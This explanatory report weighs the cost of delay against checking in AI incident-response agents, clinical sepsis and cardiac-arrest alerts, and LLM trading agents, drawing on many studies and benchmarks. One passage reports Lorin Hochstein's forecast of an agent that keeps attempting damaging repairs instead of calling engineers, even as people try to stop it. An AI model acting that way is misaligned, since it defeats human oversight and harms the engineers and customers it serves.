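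The silence probably did little harm this time, because no engineer was waiting for the report. Somarouthu points out that a human investigation would not have started at that hour. Customers were still getting stalled replies, but no engineer was about to restart something on a hunch. On a weekday afternoon with four engineers on a call, the same silence could do much more harm. It is longer than the break-even wait in the invented $1,000-a-minute outage, even for engineers who never give up.

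The team restricts what the agent can do. Across its investigations, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. Unattended sessions have read-only access by default, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. The agent may draft a code change, but a person must review it, and only people may close a ticket or change its severity. The access system enforces most of these limits, so they hold even if the model does not follow its instructions.

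Somarouthu says the rule about ruling out rival hypotheses helped more than any improvement in the underlying model. An earlier case suggests why. An alarm seemed to show that a whole model had run short of capacity, but the agent matched each error to the server group that handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. The likely cause was therefore an uneven division of quotas between the groups, and investigating it exposed a bug in another team's software. If the agent had reported its first impression and stopped, the engineers might have added capacity across the whole model to no effect.

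All of this comes from the vendor, which sells the tool that the agent runs on, chose which cases to describe, and does not say how often the diagnoses are right. It does report a median of 13.6 minutes over about 250 investigations in a representative month, so the Sunday case was typical in length. Anthropic, also writing about its own product, reports a median of 14 minutes between when an incident is opened and Claude's first analysis. In the fastest cases, Claude identified the root cause in that first analysis within four minutes.

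### How often do agents find the right cause?

Independent tests give a better idea of accuracy. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) notes that on OpenRCA, an early test built from 335 real failures, the best model found the cause in only about 11% of cases. Scores on newer tests are much higher. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 faults in two demonstration systems, and the best results were 78% for an online shop and 68% for a train-ticket service. The tests are too different for these figures to measure progress exactly.

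Lyu also recorded whether the models had gathered the evidence needed to confirm their answers. GPT-5 named the right cause without that evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket cases. If it had been allowed to name only confirmed causes, it would have had to withhold a correct answer or keep investigating in about three cases out of ten. The engineers would have gained from hearing those answers early, but they couldn't have told them apart from the wrong ones. Each fault in this test is a fixed snapshot, so nothing gets worse while the model gathers evidence.

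*SREGym* does measure time. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 took about 11 minutes on average to diagnose a fault, counting runs that hit the 30-minute limit as 30 minutes, and it found the right cause in about 40% of runs. Repair took about 22 minutes. If the agent had stayed silent until it finished diagnosing, engineers would have waited about 11 minutes for a diagnosis that was more likely wrong than right.

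Longer investigations do not reliably produce better results. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) keeps a simulated service running while changes and faults accumulate. With Kimi K2.5, the agents that used their tools most heavily processed 5.4 to 7.2 million tokens (fragments of text) per run, while two simpler methods used under 0.7 million and did at least as well overall. Keep-agent, which depends heavily on fixed rules, scored highest and was the only method to handle any fault from start to finish, but it did so for only one fault in 57 with Kimi K2.5 and two in 59 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most attempts failed at the repair. Newer models may well do better, but these results give little support for letting an agent investigate without a time limit in the hope that it will eventually fix the problem.

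### When a wrong diagnosis is worse than none

Palcuie has seen Claude make the same mistake six or seven times. The servers that run Claude keep a cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed. If they lose the cache, they have to process many prompts again. On a graph, requests roughly double when the errors appear. From this, Claude concludes that demand has risen and the company needs more servers, when the engineers should be restoring the cache. Palcuie finds that this explanation immediately convinces new members of the team.

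Claude's answer is grounded, because requests really did double, and querying the same data again would only confirm it. The agent lacks a test that would come out differently if the rival explanation were true, such as a count of new requests from customers, which might show no increase. A verify-first policy that requires only supporting evidence would not catch this mistake. The Kiro team's rule is stricter, because it requires the agent to look for evidence against the alternatives, but it can't help with an alternative that the agent never thinks of. Palcuie can add the lost store to Claude's instructions, but expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations.

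Continuing to investigate takes longer, but it can correct an early diagnosis. On New Year's Eve, people using Claude Opus 4.5 began to get server errors, and within seconds Claude had traced them to a bug in the code that handles images. It kept looking and found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts, which belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 that somebody had created at nine a minute. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported a bug without contacting the account-abuse team, so the extra queries changed whom to call. Claude could still have reported the image bug at once and then looked at the accounts.

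InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) describes research, presented by J. Paul Reed, in which people did substantially better with a correct AI diagnosis than with no AI, and significantly worse with an incorrect one. Salter's *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (2026) quotes Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, who says the harm from bad predictions is much larger than the benefit from good ones.

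This imbalance sets a minimum accuracy for an agent's reports. If a correct diagnosis saves G minutes and a wrong one wastes L, a report helps on average only if:

chance that it is right > L / (G + L)

Suppose that a correct diagnosis saves the engineers five minutes and a wrong one wastes fifteen. The agent's reports then save time on average only if it is right more than 75% of the time. If it is right half the time, each report wastes an average of five minutes. If a check raises its accuracy to 90%, each report saves an average of three minutes. Engineers who sat idle for ten minutes waiting for the check would still lose seven minutes overall, so they should keep investigating while the agent checks.

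The formula assumes that people believe everything the agent says equally, but Allspaw notes that responders judge a colleague's claim by their past experience with that person and by how the person reached the conclusion. Long finds it much easier to weigh a colleague's brief remark than an AI's "wall of text", and puts AI in the same category as people who are often wrong and never in doubt. If the agent said how sure it was and what it had ruled out, engineers could discount weak guesses, which would reduce the loss from wrong ones.

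Many organisations don't know how accurate their agents are. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports on a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries. Splunk sells monitoring software. In the survey, 62% said they frequently use agents to work out why systems failed, and 56% said they cannot measure the quality of what the agents produce. Those who can't measure quality can't tell whether their agents are above or below the 75% threshold.

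Most of those surveyed were still positive about agents. In *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, Palmer (2026) reports that 86% said AI had helped them detect problems faster. But 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve, partly because of the time spent double-checking the agents' answers, which engineers call the "verification tax". An agent that checks its answer but doesn't show the evidence can make people wait twice, first for its check and then for their own. Kiro's agent links each claim to the query behind it, which should shorten the second check. The survey records people's impressions, so it can't establish how much time anyone saved or lost.

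### Should the agent respond first?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should take over the first response and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Companies set their alarms to go off rarely, because each one may wake an engineer. If an agent answers them, a company can run thousands more checks and notice small problems before they grow. The agent would close false alarms with a written reason, prepare repairs for real faults, and call an engineer with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a company on this idea, but the argument about engineers' attention is sound. Nobody needs to hear about a false alarm, so the agent does no harm by staying silent about it.

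He also proposes a trial that any team could run. The team picks its noisiest alarm, gives an agent read-only access, and has it post its assessment whenever the alarm fires, before an engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often its engineers reached a conclusion that the agent had not. The trial is safe and takes little effort, but engineers who read the agent's assessment first may adopt it, as Palcuie's new colleagues did, which would make the agent look better than it is. Some of the engineers should write down their own view before they read the agent's.

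The plan depends on the agent recognising when it can't handle an incident. In Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the engineer Lorin Hochstein replies that agents will probably resolve many incidents and then meet one they can't. Hochstein fears that the agent, instead of calling someone, will keep trying repairs that make things worse, and that people will join only after several failures. They would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since. They may even have to fight the agent as it keeps making changes.

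This is a forecast, and Surfing Complexity gives no example of an outage that went this way. But the silence it describes is more dangerous than a slow diagnosis, because the system is changing while the engineers hear nothing. An agent that is allowed to make repairs should therefore report each attempt as it happens, and call a person after a fixed number of failures or a fixed time, even if it still has ideas to try.

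Long would avoid the problem by giving agents read-only access during incidents. In Salter's article, Long argues that write access broad enough to be useful is probably also dangerous, and that incidents are confusing enough without people having to undo a strange decision made at an AI's speed. But a read-only agent can't restore service, so it is useful only if people hear from it in time.

Many managers would go further than Long. Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), a survey of 300 IT decision-makers by another seller of monitoring tools, found 52% comfortable with letting AI fully repair incidents on its own. Google's *AI in SRE* takes a middle course, in which an agent starts with human approval for its actions and gains independence in steps. The agent must log the hypotheses it considered and its level of confidence, and each proposed action is assessed for risk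 under current conditions. Taking a group of servers out of use, for example, might be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at peak demand. Under such rules, the amount of checking depends on the action, so an agent could report a suspicion freely and still need approval to act on it.

Handing the first response to an agent may also make people worse at the incidents they still handle. Palcuie worries that junior engineers will no longer learn from easy failures, and that senior ones will lose their feel for how the system behaves. InfoQ suggests regular simulated incidents to keep them in practice. Without that practice, engineers who lose patience with a silent agent will act on poorer guesses.

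## Does a clinical warning still help when it comes late?

Hospitals have used predictive alerts for years, and researchers have tested some of them in randomised trials, so the evidence on late warnings is better in medicine than in software operations. Much of it concerns lead time, which is the time between a warning's arrival and the point when people notice the problem or act on their own. If a nurse already suspects an infection and has called the doctor, an infection alert has no lead time and, even if correct, gives nobody a reason to do anything differently.

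### What an hour's delay costs in sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors try to start antibiotics and fluids early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase, and one patient in ten would die even with immediate treatment, an hour's delay adds about 4 deaths per 1,000 patients. A ten-minute delay adds fewer than one, and a three-hour delay adds about 12. Sepsis therefore usually leaves time for a check that takes minutes, but not for one that takes several hours.

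The 4% figure is an association drawn largely from observational data. Researchers compared patients who happened to be treated early with those treated late, and the two groups differ in other ways. Doctors tend to treat the most obviously ill patients first, which makes delay look less harmful than it is. Delay can also look more harmful than it is, because patients with confusing symptoms wait longer and may do badly for other reasons. Researchers could avoid these biases by delaying treatment at random, but an ethics committee is unlikely to allow that for patients with sepsis. The figure is also an average, and an hour's delay probably does much more harm to a patient in shock than to one with a mild case.

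### A twenty-second lead in Copenhagen

A cardiac arrest leaves far less time. The heart has stopped pumping, and until an ambulance arrives the patient depends on someone nearby to press on their chest. The emergency dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what the caller says and then explain what to do.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether a model could help dispatchers recognize cardiac arrest sooner. The model monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a set threshold, a program randomly either showed the dispatcher a conspicuous on-screen alert or recorded the time of the alert without showing it. Dispatchers who accepted an alert were to send an ambulance and a doctor's car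 at once. The trial ran for 16 months, and the main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to the model's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time to the dispatcher's recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
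| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The model was faster than the dispatchers, but they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert they could see and 22 seconds after one they could not. By the time the model raised an alert, the dispatcher had heard the words that triggered it and was probably already asking whether the patient was breathing. Even a dispatcher who trusted the alert completely would have gained only about 20 seconds on average, less than half the time it took to get from recognising the arrest to giving instructions.

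The short lead cannot be the whole explanation, because dispatchers in the first group never recognised 22 of the arrests even though the alert was on their screens. They had some reason to doubt the alerts, since about 82% of those in that group were false. Blomberg and colleagues also say that they should have trained the dispatchers more thoroughly to use the system. The dispatchers may also have learned from earlier alerts which phrases to listen for, which would have improved their performance on calls with a hidden alert and made the two groups more alike.

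The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. Recognition without alerts was so high partly because the trial included only calls the model had flagged, and arrests that are easier for the model to recognise are probably easier for people too. Among all 1,110 arrests in the calls the model processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% and the model 85.0%.

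If the dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest. A dispatcher can send an ambulance while still asking questions, and call it back if it isn't needed. Whether recognising one more arrest justifies 28 unnecessary journeys depends on how many ambulances the city has to spare.

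### Alerts that arrive with the diagnosis

Sepsis develops over hours, so a model has more time to detect it before the staff do. The best-known attempt comes from Epic Systems, whose electronic health record system many American hospitals use. Its sepsis model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) compared alerts from the model's first version with outcomes in 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. The median lead time was 0 minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset. Even a timely score could reach staff late, because the alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's record.

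The model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases when an alert counted only if sepsis followed within six hours, the period Epic recommends. It detected 41.5%, almost three times as many, when any alert during the hospital stay counted, however late.

A model can gain accuracy by waiting because a patient's record fills up with test results and the doctor's own decisions. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that the first version of the sepsis model did badly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's warnings partly reflected what the doctor already suspected.

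The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kamran and colleagues in which the first version had an AUC of 0.62 over the whole stay. Using only the scores from before treatment lowered the AUC to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

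Suppose one model catches 40% of sepsis cases four hours before doctors do, and another catches 80%, but only at the moment doctors notice them. The second model does twice as well on the usual measure, the share of cases caught. But if doctors treat at once, and each hour of earlier treatment prevents 4 deaths per 1,000 patients treated, the first model prevents about six deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis and the second prevents none.

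### Does the newer version warn earlier?

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and Dutta and colleagues tested it in 198,494 visits at one system in the north-eastern United States. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues studied the version without local tuning in 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

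| Study | Version | Sepsis cases detected | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostermayer and colleagues | 1 | 41.5%, including late alerts | 31% | 0 minutes |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, tuned | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13% to 26% | 1.9 to 10.3 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, tuned | 82% | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not tuned | 62% | 14.5% | 2 hours |

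The second version does warn earlier. Wong and colleagues also measured its lead over the doctors. They assumed a doctor had noticed sepsis at the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). For the cases it caught, the median lead was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours, which is long enough to examine the patient, run a test and start treatment.

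This lead depends partly on how the onset of sepsis is defined. When Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same patients and scores, the median lead was 1.4, 3.4 or 4.5 hours. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, although another measure, which is more sensitive to false alarms, improved. Leaving out scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order made almost no difference. Some of the model's apparent performance may therefore come from the period when a doctor has begun to suspect sepsis but has not yet acted on it.

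The second version also has a silent period, because its scores are erratic in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Epic advises researchers and hospitals to discard those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the four systems. At the University of Michigan, where the share was highest, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total. Waiting for the blood count makes the scores more reliable, but the patients who deteriorate fastest get no usable warning. Doctors may recognise many of these patients without help, since they are often visibly ill on arrival.

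Tuttle and colleagues show how the scoring method can make a model that produces a new prediction every 15 minutes look better than it is. Most studies judge each patient by a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues first took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, a window that nobody can identify until afterwards. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. This method doesn't count false alarms outside the eight-hour window, and it gives the model an AUC of 0.86.

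They then judged the predictions as a doctor would see them, checking each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Using the untuned version may partly explain this poor result, because Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 from a tuned version with the same eight-hour limit. But false alerts were still a problem in their study. Staff at the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

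Hospitals often respond by muting further alerts for a patient after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then hides a well-timed alert. A doctor who sees no warning on a muted record could easily take that as reassurance.

### Alerts that arrived in time

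*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies in which clinicians received an AI system's output during real or simulated care. In all four studies of sepsis, the alerts improved how quickly or how completely staff treated it, but the evidence that the alerts saved lives is weaker.

The largest sepsis study examined the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. When the system raised an alert, a doctor or nurse had to confirm or dismiss it in the patient's record. The system flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they had received antibiotics. Among these patients, those whose alert was confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest (a relative reduction of 18.7%), after adjustment for other differences.

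The quick confirmations weren't randomized, though. Staff may have confirmed the clearest cases first, or confirmed faster on well-staffed wards, and either could lower the death rate even if the alert had no effect. Taj and colleagues rate the risk of bias as serious for this reason. A Korean trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), has the same weakness. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert, but staff chose those patients themselves.

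A trial at a hospital in Thailand avoids part of this problem by randomly assigning whole emergency department shifts to either a machine-learning alert on a shared display or a conventional rule-based alert. With the machine-learning alert, 68.4% of 256 patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of 318 patients with the rule-based alert. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. If each hour of delay adds 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, saving four minutes would prevent about one death in 4,000 patients, far too few for a trial of this size to detect. The patients who gained most were probably those who would otherwise have waited well over an hour.

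An American trial with 598 patients achieved a larger gain by flagging the patient's record for the doctor and automatically messaging a pharmacist, who could start preparing the drugs. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Taj and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as low.

Who receives an alert also mattered in another American system, which sent its alerts to nurses. Treatment came sooner only when a nurse responded that they would tell the doctor immediately. The system also abstains from scoring patients whose data look unlike anything in its training.

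The strongest evidence on deaths comes from an early warning system that uses a different source of data, nurses' notes. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without the system. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with it and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Nurses often start checking a patient more closely, and writing more, before the vital signs are clearly abnormal. A system that alerts the rest of the team to this concern can plausibly gain time, whereas one that detects a doctor's antibiotic order cannot.

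Using fewer inputs is another way to avoid waiting. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) examines 164,761 admissions at three Korean hospitals that introduced an alert based on four routine vital signs. Nurses already record these, so the model does not have to wait for lab results. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths in hospital by 15%. The hospitals introduced the system at different times, which helps separate its effect from general trends, but the study was not randomised.

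### Moving the check to after the warning

Most of these systems rely on the patient's nurse or doctor to judge the alert and then call for help. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, removed that step. It uses another Epic model, which scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of rapid decline. When a patient reaches the highest risk band, the system messages the hospital's rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to the bedside. According to Becker's Hospital Review, RWJBarnabas bypassed the bedside nurse and the attending doctor to reduce their administrative work and prevent delays.

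Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 *NEJM AI* study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the change, the team assessed patients in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

People still check every warning under this arrangement, but at the bedside, after it has gone out. The worst result of a false alarm is usually an unnecessary visit, so the hospitals can send the alert unconfirmed. The system also holds back alerts that would probably be useless. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) lists the excluded patients as those already in intensive care, those receiving only comfort care, and those with a rapid response or sepsis alert in the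 past six hours.

The study compared patients before and after a change, so Pennic overstates the result in writing that it "proved" the alerts reduced deaths. The odds of death were 24% lower in the raw figures but 18% lower after adjustment for risk, so the later patients were apparently somewhat less ill to begin with. The hospitals had also trained their staff, and some were moving to Epic's record system around the same time. The researchers credit the combination of training, greater awareness and alerts.

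A slower design has also produced good results. Taj and colleagues review a study of 19 American hospitals in which nurses at a remote centre looked at hourly risk scores and contacted the rapid response team only when they judged it necessary. Patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started the programme. That study was not randomised either, and no trial has compared the two designs directly. Having a person review an alert first probably does little harm if the review takes minutes and the model is hours ahead, but in Copenhagen the lead was 20 seconds and a review would have used up all of it.

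### Slow software

A warning can also come late because the software is slow. In 2003, David Bates and colleagues included "speed is everything" among their ten "commandments" for clinical decision support, the software that advises doctors as they work. HealthExec's *HCLF* quotes Bates's later version of the rule: "If the system doesn't deliver quickly, nothing else really matters."

In practice, a short delay matters more for some warning systems than for others. A sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes loses almost nothing if the calculation takes five seconds longer, but a warning about a drug interaction has to appear while the doctor is still writing the prescription. Five seconds later, the doctor may have signed it and opened another patient's record. After enough delays, the doctor may stop consulting the system.

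Hospitals may not notice when their software slows down. Rubins, Wright and colleagues point out in *Importance of clinical decision support system response time monitoring* that monitoring usually tracks how often alerts fire and ignores how long the system takes to produce them. If an outside service that supplies the advice starts taking twenty seconds to respond instead of half a second, the daily number of alerts may stay the same. The risk grows as more hospitals rely on such web-based services.

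Language models may add further delay, particularly if they search for sources or check their answers first. There is little evidence yet on how this affects emergency care. In the only language-model trial in the review by Taj and colleagues, 50 doctors worked on written cases instead of treating live patients. Those who could use GPT-4, which is now several generations old, scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning. Those without it scored 74%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

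The Copenhagen trial also had too little computing power, and because of server downtime the model processed only about three quarters of the 226,130 incoming calls. Even if the trial had hidden no alerts, a blank screen could have meant either that the call had no warning signs or that the server was down.

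## Can a trading system afford to check before it acts?

In the fastest kinds of trading, an order that arrives a hundred-thousandth of a second late can be worth nothing because another firm has already taken the profit, whereas a sepsis warning that arrives a minute late is still nearly as useful. Other trading decisions allow seconds, hours or days, and a firm that uses a language model for those can choose whether to check first.

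### Races for a stale quote

A quote is a price at which a trader offers to buy or sell. It becomes stale when the market moves before the trader changes it. Suppose a firm offers shares at £10.00 and news makes them worth £10.01. Whoever buys them first gains a penny a share at the firm's expense, unless the firm cancels its offer in time. The second buyer gets nothing. When several firms offer the same price, the firm whose offer arrived first trades first.

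Ordinary market data record only the winners of these races. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. They had 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. For the largest British companies, they found about one race a minute in each stock. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

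An average race was worth about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). But races made up about a fifth of all trading, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in these races across the world's stock markets. Other investors pay for this, because firms that lose money on stale quotes charge more to offer quotes.

Language models play no part in these races. The models that Kang and colleagues tried at trading took roughly 0.4 to 1.3 seconds to respond, long enough for tens of thousands of races in a row. Even the fastest trading programs can run simple checks that engineers built in beforehand, such as a limit on order size. Regulators require brokers to run some of these checks before every order, and Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show why they are needed.

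Language models are better suited to slower decisions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies, 80 of which tested agents' trades in real or simulated markets. The agents pick stocks, divide money among investments, look for patterns that predict prices and limit risk. Most of this work leaves time to consult a source. But only 47 of the 80 studies counted trading costs explicitly, and only 47 specified how orders would be carried out. If a study assumes that an agent always trades at the price it first saw, it will miss any money lost because the price moved while the agent was checking.

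### A simulated market that charges for delay

Kang and colleagues built HFTBench to include the cost of a slow answer. It replays second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024, the day of a worldwide sell-off. Each agent starts with $10,000. Every second, all agents receive the same information, including recent prices, the gap between buying and selling prices, the money they have left and the time remaining in the session.

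When the gap exceeds 2%, the agents start deciding whether to trade. The simulated exchange ranks them by response time and gives the fastest the best price, which worsens linearly with delay. The simulation then waits a minute before offering another opportunity, and compares the agents' profits at the end of the day.

The agents ran on Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. Larger models in the family are more accurate but slower. An operator can speed up any of them by storing its numbers less precisely. Using 8 bits per number instead of 16 can double the speed with almost no loss of quality, while 4 bits can double it again but often ruins the answers. Kang and colleagues' method, FPX, measures how much each layer's output changes at 4 bits, then uses 4 bits in the layers that change least and 8 bits in the rest.

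| Model size (parameters) | Precision | Response time | Profit or loss for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 bits | 1,302 ms | +17.20% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits | 801 ms | +23.14% |
| 14 billion | FPX, 20% of layers at 4 bits | 713 ms | +26.52% |
| 14 billion | FPX, 40% of layers at 4 bits | 623 ms | +12.93% |
| 7 billion | 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| 7 billion | 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.94% |
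| 7 billion | FPX, 10% of layers at 4 bits | 386 ms | −7.25% |

The best agent was neither the fastest nor the most accurate. The 14-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision should have made the best decisions, but it responded too late to get the best prices. The 7-billion-parameter models responded sooner but lost money. When FPX reduced 60% of the larger model's layers to 4 bits, the agent made no profit.

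FPX raised the best agent's daily yield by 3.4 percentage points over the same model at 8 bits, and by 9.3 points over the same model at 16 bits. Kang and colleagues report a boost of "up to 26.52%", but that figure is the agent's whole profit for the day.

HFTBench did not test checks, but its results allow a rough estimate of how much profit one would lose. The 8-bit model is almost as accurate as the 16-bit one, so delay probably explains most of the difference between their profits. That difference is 5.9 points for half a second of delay, or about 1.2 points per 100 milliseconds. If that rate held for longer delays, a 1.5-second search like those in *TADDLE* would remove about 18 of the 8-bit model's 23 points. The search would be worthwhile only if it improved the agent's decisions enough to gain more than 18 points.

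This estimate depends on a penalty that the designers chose. If the penalty had risen more slowly with delay, the slow 16-bit model might have won. In real trading, the slower trader may get nothing instead of a slightly worse price. Kang and colleagues note that competing traders close such gaps within milliseconds, long before any of these models could respond. The profits are also unrealistic, since at 26.52% a day, $10,000 would grow to more than $100,000 in ten trading days.

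The results cover only two stocks on one day, so chance may also matter a lot. The agents in the last two rows of the table are nearly identical, with response times 8 milliseconds apart, yet one lost 5.7 points more than the other. A firm would need its own data to decide how long to spend on a check.

### Two false headlines

News trading gives a firm more time, and checking can prevent expensive mistakes. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, according to KQED, a message on the Associated Press's Twitter account reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. Hackers had sent it. Foxman and Phillips report in *Markets briefly plunge after AP's hacked Twitter account falsely reports White House explosions* that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen 0.8% by 1:10. Reuters estimated that the fall briefly wiped out $136.5 billion. The Associated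 Press (2013) announced the hack at 1:12, and prices quickly recovered.

DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the tweet never appeared on the agency's news wire, the service that supplies other media. A program could have searched the wire in a second or two, but finding nothing there at 1:08 would not have proved the tweet false, since the agency might have posted on Twitter first.

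Selling without a check was not necessarily foolish, either. Suppose the market has already dropped 0.8%, and a trader expects it to fall another 5% if the story is true and to recover fully if it is false. Let p be the chance that the story is true. If confirmation would come too late to act on, selling now is better on average when:

p × 5 > (1 − p) × 0.8

This holds for any p above about 14%, so a trader who thought the story was probably false could still have good reason to sell. Searching the wire would have been worthwhile if finding nothing there could bring the trader's estimate below 14% before the price moved much further.

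The second episode lasted longer. On 7 April 2025, investors were desperate for relief from President Trump's new tariffs. The times below are in New York time and come from CNN's *How Actual 'Fake News' on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025). The market figures come from Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
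| About 8:30 | Fox News asks Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett replies that Trump will decide |
| 10:08 | The S&P 500 begins a steep rise |
| 10:11 | A small account on X posts that, according to Hassett, Trump is considering a pause |
| 10:13 | An account with more than 800,000 followers copies the post |
| 10:15 | Presenters on the business channel CNBC read out the claim, and a banner soon repeats it |
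| 10:18 | The index has gained $2.4 trillion in ten minutes |
| 10:19 | Reuters sends out an alert, citing CNBC |
| 10:41 | After a White House denial, the index has lost $2.5 trillion |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws its alert |

Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8% swing in about half an hour. CNBC corrected the story on air within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact. The index closed down 0.2%. Anyone who bought near the top and sold after the denial lost heavily, while those who ignored the story lost nothing by it.

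The claim's origin is uncertain. The market was rising three minutes before the first known post, and the person behind that account told followers that trading desks had been circulating the headline since 10:09. NBC News could not confirm that the account was the original source.

The sources also appeared to confirm one another. CNBC's presenters had been searching their screens for news that would explain the sudden rise, so the rise made the headline more believable. After the 2013 hoax, *The Economist* had suggested that trading programs should "look for multiple sources to confirm stories". At 10:20, a program following this advice could have counted X, CNBC and Reuters as three sources for the claim, though Reuters was only repeating CNBC, and CNBC had taken the claim from elsewhere.

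A better check would have been to search the interview transcript for the words attributed to Hassett. The interview was more than an hour and a half old, and the search would have taken seconds and shown that he had not said them there. He could have said them somewhere else, but their absence from the transcript would have been good reason to hold back.

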